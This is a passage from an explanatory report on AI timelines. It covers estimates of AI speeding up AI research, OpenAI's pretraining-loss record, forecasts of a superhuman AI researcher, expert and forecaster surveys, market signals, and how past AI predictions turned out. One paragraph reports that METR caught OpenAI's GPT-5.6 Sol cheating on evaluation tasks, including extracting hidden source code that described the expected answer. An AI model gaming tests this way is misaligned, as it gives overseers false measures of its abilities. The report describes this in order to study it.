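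Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the document put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The reviewers in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The agreement between the two estimates is only partly reassuring, because both come from Anthropic's data.

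### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A second company, OpenAI, published data on 22 November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) records how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to adopt this measure as a shared basis for safety standards.

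The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. At each step the model assigns a probability to the piece of text that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so better predictions give a lower score. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next piece rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

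In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the loss scores. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one. Pachocki also thinks a rapid succession of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

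The loss fell seven times as fast partly because the earlier decline was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, but the gains came from later stages of training, which this measure leaves out. The sevenfold ratio therefore doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast.

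The measurement may also be unreliable, because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces after GPT-4 and the scores may not correct for this. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that the test sample is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely. Even if the acceleration is real, the record doesn't show what caused it, since larger training runs and better algorithms would lower the loss whether or not AI had helped. The record makes METR's finding of faster progress more believable, but adds little support for the guess that AI is responsible for 80% of it.

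### From a faster pace to a forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project published its new forecast five days after METR's assessment, which Lifland and colleagues call their biggest single source. They estimate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. The figure can be reconstructed by taking 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate, which gives about 0.7. Three months earlier, even in the group's most aggressive forecast, the chance of so large an effect by November 2026 was less than 4%.

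The group then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. The first four in this table extend recent trends without allowing for any further acceleration from AI.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
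| Extend Anthropic's record of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The last method simulates many futures under different assumptions and discards those in which AI's effect in November 2026 is wrong. Also requiring a 1.2-fold effect in May 2026 gives a later date, because many of the futures this excludes had AI's effect growing faster.

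All the authors concluded that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The authors published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, but doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

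Most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so they agree more closely than independent methods would. Their results also depend heavily on METR's estimate. If 1.4 is the better figure for the overall acceleration and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI's own effect is only about 1.3. That is the top of the range that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and it would have been much less surprising. METR's Thomas Kwa used a simpler model, listed in METR's *Notes*, to forecast 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, but he published it in February 2026, before any of this evidence was available.

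**Illustration: what a 1.7-fold speed adds up to.** Suppose that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast today. If the speed stays constant, a company makes 20 months of past progress in the next 12 months (12 × 1.7). If the loop strengthens, the gain above 1, which is 0.7 today, might double every six months. The speed after t months is then

1 + 0.7 × 2^(t/6)

Progress reaches 2.4 times its past pace after six months and 3.8 times after a year, so the year brings about 30 months of progress at the past pace. If the company instead runs into bottlenecks, the gain might halve every six months, and the year would bring about 17 months of such progress.

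| What happens to the gain above 1 | Past progress made in one year | Past progress made in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every six months | 17 months | 30 months |
| Stays at 0.7 | 20 months | 41 months |
| Doubles every six months | 30 months | 115 months |

The idea of doubling the gain above 1 comes from the AI Futures Project's August update, where Lifland and colleagues apply it to programmers' productivity with a median doubling time of five months. Nobody has measured how quickly the gain in overall progress grows, so the six-month doubling time here is an assumption. It hardly matters for the first few months, but by the end of the second year it makes the difference between two and a half years of past progress and nearly ten.

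### What could weaken the loop

Computing power is the most obvious possible bottleneck. Cotra's formula assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. But if every experiment needs a fixed number of chips, more labour adds nothing once all the chips are in use. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far labour can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of their economic model, and the results differed.

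Anthropic's recent record suggests that this limit had not stopped the acceleration by October 2026, since the company sped up without faster growth in training computation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. AI can also help a company get more out of the chips it already has. A training program that runs 52 times as fast leaves room for many more experiments, although Anthropic's test used only a small model. METR's note on the economics of the loop considers several possible limits, including data and computing power, and doesn't find overwhelming evidence for any of them. That is a reason to take rapid acceleration seriously, but it doesn't rule the limits out.

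Experiments also take time. Suppose a project needs five days of staff work and five days of waiting for a model to train. If AI makes the staff ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half days, so it finishes 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast staff could only double the pace. Companies can avoid some of the waiting by running more experiments at once, but they can't use a new training method until they have trained a model with it. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model in August, which made very fast acceleration less likely, so later forecasts from that model partly account for it.

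A harder objection is that AI may not develop good research judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is still much weaker than people at deciding which problems matter and which results to trust, and that today's training methods may never fix this. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI research agent to an apple-picking robot that may reach only the low apples. Such a robot speeds up the harvest until the low branches are bare, after which people on ladders pick the rest at their old pace.

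Anthropic replies that progress depends less on rare insights than on scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this well. If choosing a direction is 5% of the work and AI does the rest almost instantly, people could do up to 20 times as much work, even if Claude's judgement never improved. But Anthropic is assuming that most of the value comes from the other 95%, which the critics dispute.

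Some evidence suggests that Claude's judgement is improving. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked different Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. The best model in November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The improvement between models is informative, but the 64% is weak evidence that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had done badly.

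Finally, the gains may be confined to work that is easy to measure. METR's main estimate comes from test scores, and METR is uncertain how well they reflect ability outside tests. The only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration was an index of machine-learning tasks that gave models just five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that this is because developers had not focused their recent training on such conditions. OpenAI's loss record is some evidence that the gains are broader, because predicting text is a much broader skill than passing tests, but OpenAI used code as its sample.

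Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow ability at AI research from broad ability at economically valuable work. If a company's models improved only at AI research, it could have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and still lack a system that beats the best lawyers or doctors. It could then set its AI researchers to work on the missing skills, but neither METR's scores nor OpenAI's loss record indicates how long that would take.

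## Asking experts, forecasters and markets

METR's chart and the studies of AI research mostly concern software, so neither directly gives a date for AI that outperforms people in every desk job. Researchers who want such a date usually ask people for one. They choose a group, describe an event, collect estimates and combine them into one forecast. Any of these choices can move the result by years.

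### The surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a poll they ran in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people, and 170 replied. Some had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI or one of two conferences on AGI, some belonged to the Greek AI association, and some were among the 100 most-cited authors in the field. They were asked by what year there would be a 50% chance that a machine could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answer was 2040, but the mean was 2081.

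The mean and median differ so much because respondents could not choose a year before 2012 but could choose one as late as 5000. Changing one answer from 2200 to 5000 would have raised the mean by more than 15 years without changing the median. Both figures exclude the 4% of respondents who answered "never".

Later surveys focused on published researchers and asked about a harder milestone. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task instead of most professions. Grace and colleagues asked the same question in 2022 and 2023, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar survey from 2019.

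| When asked | Who answered | Event | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 machine-learning researchers | HLMI | 2061 |
| 2019 | 524 machine-learning researchers | Machines can do every or almost every human task | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | HLMI | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | HLMI | 2047 |

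People quote the last row most often. A journal published the survey in October 2025, but researchers answered it in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's launch and before most of the systems in this report existed.

The expected date moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after moving by only one year in the previous six. The larger sample doesn't seem to explain the change. Grace and colleagues invited authors from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, but those from the original two gave much the same answers as the rest. Researchers' forecasts for particular skills changed much less than their forecasts for general ability. For 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the expected date came forward by one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later.

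A sample of 2,778 also gives a very precise estimate of the average opinion, but it doesn't make that opinion more likely to be right. Only 15% of the people contacted took part, although Grace and colleagues checked whether this had skewed the results and found no sign of a large bias.

### A 69-year gap between two similar questions

The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every job, which it called full automation of labour. The forecast was 2116, 69 years later than the forecast of 2047 for HLMI, when machines could do every task, even though full automation of labour as defined is barely a harder test.

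The questions also differed in ways other than the words "task" and "occupation". Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the other question had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, and had then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking of the hardest job to automate just before giving a date for all jobs could easily make that date later. The gap between the answers to the two questions has been more than sixty years in all three surveys that used both.

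The format of the question also affects the forecast. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Answers in the first format put a 50% chance 17 years away, in 2040, while those in the second put it 34 years away, in 2057. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, combines both formats in its "aggregate forecast", so the well-known 2047 date depends partly on how many people got each format.

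This is probably because most respondents had no settled forecast to report. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. The rest were probably working out an answer on the spot, and people who do that rely on cues in the question.

Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If a researcher thinks her area has covered 40% in ten years, the remaining 60% would take another 15 at the same pace. The median result was 19 years, close to the direct HLMI answer and far from the answer for occupations. But each estimate covers only the researcher's own area, and machines couldn't do everything until the slowest area reached human level.

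The shift towards earlier dates is better supported than any particular date. Between 2022 and 2023 the forecast for full automation of labour also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116, and even the answer format that produced later dates put HLMI earlier than the combined 2022 forecast had. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that several forecasting methods have shifted towards earlier dates, while the exact years remain very sensitive to definitions. Over a longer period the pattern is less consistent. In 2016 the forecast for full automation of labour was 2136, earlier than the 2022 forecast. When the 2019 survey questioned some of the 2016 respondents again, their combined HLMI forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change and the group were both small enough that this could be chance.

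### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to fix some of these problems by surveying the same panel every month. At its launch in 2025, the panel had more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies. It also had 60 superforecasters, who earned that title in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public.

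Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every desk occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median forecast was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. They gave only an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100 at all, so their overall probability for 2039 is about 20%.

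Strictly, the question was when more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. This lets the institute score the forecasts, but a demanding panel might not agree until years after others had accepted the system as AGI.

The institute initially misreported the answers to an earlier question of this kind. It had asked members to predict what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that a "rapid progress" scenario best matched reality. The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that a predicted vote share isn't a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 95% sure that she'll win. The institute corrected the wording and maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

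Respondents to the same spring survey predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach on METR's tasks by the end of 2026. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

The median expert predicted that the horizon would grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the remaining 8.4 months. That is about 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months, which matches METR's long-run pace. At the faster pace of one doubling every four months, the horizon would reach 6.4 hours.

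METR published a measurement on 8 May, while the survey was still open. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes, which already exceeded the public's prediction for December and was within half an hour of the other two predictions.

The next data point was much less clear. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust.

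Faisal reports a work-week horizon for November, probably at 50% success, whereas the panel predicted horizons at 80% success. Early in 2026, the best 50% horizon was about eight times the best 80% one. If that ratio still holds, a 40-hour week at 50% success corresponds to five hours at 80%. The superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours, which would be high enough only if the ratio were above 11. All three groups therefore probably guessed too low, although the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks.

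The panel's longer forecast looks worse. The median expert expected AI to reach 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. Going from a horizon of five hours to eight takes only 0.7 doublings, or three to five months at the two paces. The experts' predictions are also hard to fit together. A horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours at the end of 2030 implies that a doubling takes more than three years. Medians from two separate questions don't have to lie on one curve, but many experts must have expected the trend either to slow sharply or to become impossible to measure.

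### Metaculus and Sentinel

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit a forecast and revise it as news comes in. The site combines the forecasts on each question. According to Grace and colleagues, its median year for AGI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. In February 2026, *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reported the site's forecasts as February 2028 for "weakly general AI" and July 2033 for "general AI", with about 1,800 participants.

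If the 2031 and 2033 dates belong to the same question, the crowd's forecast moved two years later over that period. Kokotajlo's forecast also moved later at around the same time. The same crowd's dates for the "weak" and "general" versions are five years apart, which shows how much the threshold matters.

Those figures predate the autumn's evidence, which quickly changed some minds. Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026) that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Sentinel's date and the Metaculus date for general AI may refer to different systems, so disagreement may not explain all of the five-year gap between them.

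### Would interest rates already have risen?

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money if they are wrong, so some economists try to infer AI timelines from market prices. The best-known attempt, *AGI and the EMH* (2023) by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

One argument relies on long-term interest rates after inflation. People who expect AI to make them many times richer in 20 years have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow against that future wealth. Those who expect it to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Both beliefs lead people to save less and borrow more, so interest rates should rise whether investors expect AI to go well or badly.

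Suppose investors want 3% a year after inflation to lend for 30 years. They would pay $41 today for a promise of $100. Then suppose they come to believe there is a 50% chance that an extra $100 will be almost worthless to them by then, because they'll be either very rich or dead. They would pay about half as much, and the interest rate would rise to 5.4%. If they put the chance at 10%, they would pay $37 and the rate would rise to just 3.4%.

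Long-term rates can change by 0.4 percentage points for many other reasons, including government borrowing and central bank policy. The argument is therefore a reasonable challenge to the view that investors are confident of transformative AI, but it can't show whether they ignore the possibility or give it a 10% chance.

The argument from low interest rates also assumes that investors have thought about the question and that well-informed ones can correct the price. A trader who expects transformative AI in 2035 could bet on higher rates, but she might have to hold the bet for years, and the final payoff would arrive when money was least useful to her. She could profit sooner if other investors came round to her view before the effects were obvious. If they don't, low rates show only that most investors are unconvinced.

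Interest rates also respond to expected changes in people's wealth and safety, so rates could stay low if investors expected capable AI soon but thought companies would take decades to reorganise around it.

Share prices are even harder to interpret. AI companies' shares should rise if investors expect those companies to earn the profits from replacing human labour. But competition could pass most of the gains to customers, governments could tax them or take control, and higher interest rates would reduce the present value of every company's future profits. A chipmaker's high share price could equally reflect strong demand for ordinary AI products. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment as useful evidence because investors have their own money at stake. It is evidence that investors expect AI to be valuable, but AI could be valuable without matching people at most mental work.

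### Why careful groups differ by decades

The widest disagreement now is between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. In November, the AI Futures Project gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The institute's experts gave AI about a 20% chance of beating 90th-percentile professionals by 2039.

Question wording explains a lot of the disagreement between surveys, including the 69-year gap. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) also found a median wait of 25 years for AI able to do 90% of paid human tasks, but 50 years for 99%. But wording can't explain why the AI Futures Project has an earlier date than the panel. Its forecast is for AI that beats top experts, which is harder than beating professionals at the 90th percentile, so if the two groups agreed about AI, its date should be later.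 The panel also requires a product on sale, a limited price and a majority vote, though, which could add a few years to its date.

The choice of respondents also affects the results. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticises Müller and Bostrom's poll because 72 of the 170 respondents had attended the AGI conferences and might be predisposed to expect early dates, while only 29 were leading experts. In Müller and Bostrom's own breakdown, the AGI group's median was 2040 and the most-cited authors' was 2050. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found earlier dates and less uncertainty among people at a conference on human-level AI than at two general AI conferences.

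Some surveys rely on volunteers. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecast for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030 among volunteers who had taken part in the previous year's exercise. The project is known for short timelines and its readers are more likely to volunteer, so the result is weak evidence of what experts in general think. The volunteers could still be right, since people who think AGI is close have more reason to study it, and in studying it they may have seen something others missed.

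Superforecasters are a selected group too. One commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* gives little weight to superforecasters' 2022 estimates, because they don't seem to know much about AI and because skill at predicting political events over a year or two may not carry over to predicting technology over decades. The objection about knowledge is harder to make against the 2026 panel, whose superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than the experts. Profession seems to matter little on that panel. Of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

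The poll's date explains some of the remaining gap. In the summer of 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported that the AI Futures Project's timelines had barely changed, but by November the group had moved them sharply earlier. The panel answered in spring, before OpenAI's data on pretraining and METR's assessment of Anthropic, and its members might now give earlier dates too. But they tend to revise slowly. The same 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

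Even a generous allowance for these differences, perhaps ten years for who was asked and a few more for the vote and the date, leaves much of the gap unexplained. The rest looks like real disagreement about AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also found such disagreement within the panel, where everyone answers the same questions at the same time. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty, and the other half came from disagreement between experts.

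Much of that disagreement is about what the measurements mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027* whose median forecast for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Epoch AI points out that Erdil may expect similar scores on AI tests but consider them weaker evidence of the ability to do real jobs, whereas people usually assume that someone with his view must expect slower progress on the tests. If so, both men could predict next year's test results correctly and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

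## How earlier forecasts of AI turned out

When forecasts are decades apart, a listener might check how past ones turned out. Doubters often say that human-level AI has been "twenty years away" ever since research on it began. Some early forecasts are good examples of this, though a journalist may have invented the most colourful one.

### Deadlines that passed

In one of the most quoted predictions about AI, Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". The prediction appeared in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in AGIRecord's online collection of such forecasts, counts twenty years from the book and marks the prediction as wrong in 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many early forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy,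 dates the statement to 1960, which would make the deadline 1980. Machines could not do all human work by either date. Simon did not expect them to take every job, however. He thought people would keep their greatest advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving others face to face.

Simon had been just as hopeful in a 1957 talk written with Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes his claim that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, thirty years after that deadline. Some early researchers had thought that solving chess might be roughly the same as solving AI in general, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

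The doubtful example is a quotation attributed to Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a robot in California, quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years". The machine would be able to "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". Darrach wrote that other researchers found this a little wishful and often asked for 15 years instead. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives other reasons to distrust the article, which misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky's own writing from 1967 is a safer source. He expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation, a deadline that passed in the 1990s.

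Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks led to today's AI systems, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, describes this as a prediction that AI would take over all radiology jobs by 2021, which is more than Hinton said. But Hinton's advice made sense only if hospitals would soon need far fewer radiologists, and Bouchard reports that nine years later the trend was in the opposite direction.

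Forecasts of self-driving cars failed in a similar way. In April 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said the company would have "over a million robotaxis on the road" the next year. In 2020 it had none. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public that year, long before such services were common, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

Some forecasts missed by much less. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by September at the latest. Bouchard calls this "dead wrong", which is true for the industry as a whole. At Anthropic, though, AI was writing more than 80% of new code eight months after the deadline.

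Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) collects 23 failed predictions from 1950 to 2025, one per forecaster, and all but one expected AI to advance too soon. The ratio is less damning than it sounds, because it follows largely from collecting missed deadlines, which almost always come from excessive optimism. Someone who said in 2015 that AI would take fifty years to master a skill, when it took five, would have made a bigger mistake than Amodei did, but would have no missed deadline to list.

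### Do forecasters always say twenty years?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, checked the claim that forecasters put human-level AI about twenty years away. They used 95 dated predictions, the earliest from the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. In 34 of the 95, that year was 16 to 25 years after the prediction. Predictions cluster in that range, but nearly two-thirds fall outside it.

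Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predicted dates looked the same as non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a misread spreadsheet. The column they had used to identify experts recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil and at least four other people were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by field and found that 54% of predictions from AGI specialists were for dates 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% from other AI researchers.

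The sample is also too small to reveal much about the early decades. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version without duplicates and survey averages, has only 65 predictions, six of them from before 1980. All six put human-level AI less than 30 years away. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* calculates a less than 2% chance of this if early and later forecasters had been equally optimistic. The pioneers who made public predictions were probably unusually optimistic, but six predictions can't show that forecasters have stayed that way for seventy years.

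People who published a date for human-level AI were probably more optimistic than their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50, which turned out to be right. Muehlhauser finds that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about "expert systems", programs that did one narrow job for a business.

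Some people repeatedly changed their predicted dates. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978, and in 1970 as about 1994, so these forecasts ranged from 16 to 24 years ahead.

It can be reasonable to keep forecasting that human-level AI is twenty years away. If a forecaster thinks it depends on a discovery that has a 3.4% chance of being made in any given year, the chance of the discovery within 20 years is 50%. If ten years pass without it and she learns nothing else, the chance for the next 20 years is still 50%, so she should go on saying "twenty years". Her estimate becomes harder to defend over time, because if 3.4% were correct, there would be a one in eight chance of going 60 years without the discovery.

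Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, and suggested that recent forecasts probably share their errors. AI Impacts objects that failed predictions are a biased sample of what people used to believe, because predictions of earlier dates fail first. If three people in 2000 had predicted human-level AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, only the first two could have been wrong by now.

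### Forecasts that were too cautious

Since 2021, many forecasters have made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. That year Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest to predict AI's scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters guessed far too low, and AI experts guessed lower still. Forecasters were too low again in the follow-up contest. Eli Lifland said in 2022 that he had "badly underestimated" progress on both tests, and he moved his median forecast for AGI from 2060 to 2050.

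A larger tournament in 2022 collected probability forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those of 169 superforecasters and experts with what happened. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four results that AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
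| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Even good forecasters sometimes give a 2% chance to an event that then happens, but these forecasters were surprised on all four questions. Better language models were behind all four results, so they are not independent failures, but both groups clearly expected those models to improve more slowly than they did.

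The forecasters who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about green technology. They expected companies to capture at least 30 times the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024. Their low forecasts for AI therefore didn't come from a general tendency to underestimate new technology. Across the 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these questions was unrelated to views on long-term risk, so the results can't show whose view of the distant future to trust.

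Forecasters did better in a survey about 2025. Epoch AI compared 421 people's forecasts with the year's results. The median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. Forecasts were too high for a programming test (88% against 81%) and too low for a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). They were less accurate for revenue and public opinion. Respondents expected three leading AI companies to have $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and those with short timelines were about as accurate as the rest.

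### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*AI 2027* made enough dated predictions for its authors to check them. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each measure with the scenario and estimated that, overall, the measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. In July 2026, with more data, they raised their preliminary estimate to about 75%.

The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI take over coding around the start of 2027, about 21 months later. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would take 32 months, until December 2027. At 75%, it would take 28 months, until August 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought it would happen later than these calculations suggest, around mid-2028, because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

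The headline percentage combines predictions that differed widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario's prediction for mid-2025 was 85%, and the best model scored 74.5%. METR's time horizon grew at 66% of the predicted pace when compared with the curve the group published, which contained an error, and at 104% when compared with a typical run of the group's model. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would also have raised the February estimate from about 65% to 75%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo think that method is worse.

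The forecasters were grading their own work, and the early predictions were the least dramatic. Results from 2025 couldn't test the scenario's boldest claim, that progress will accelerate sharply once AI does most AI research. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that overall progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. They also acknowledged that the scenario was clearly wrong about the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026.

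The forecasts moved both earlier and later. The first five rows of this table come from the AI Futures Project's record of its authors' median forecasts for AGI. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the project reported in April 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Years away | Lifland's median | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 8 | 2060 | 39 |
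| January 2024 | 2027 | 3 | 2038 | 14 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 3 | 2031 | 6 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 5 | 2035 | 10 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | 5 | Start of 2035 | 9 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | 3 | About mid-2033 | 7 |

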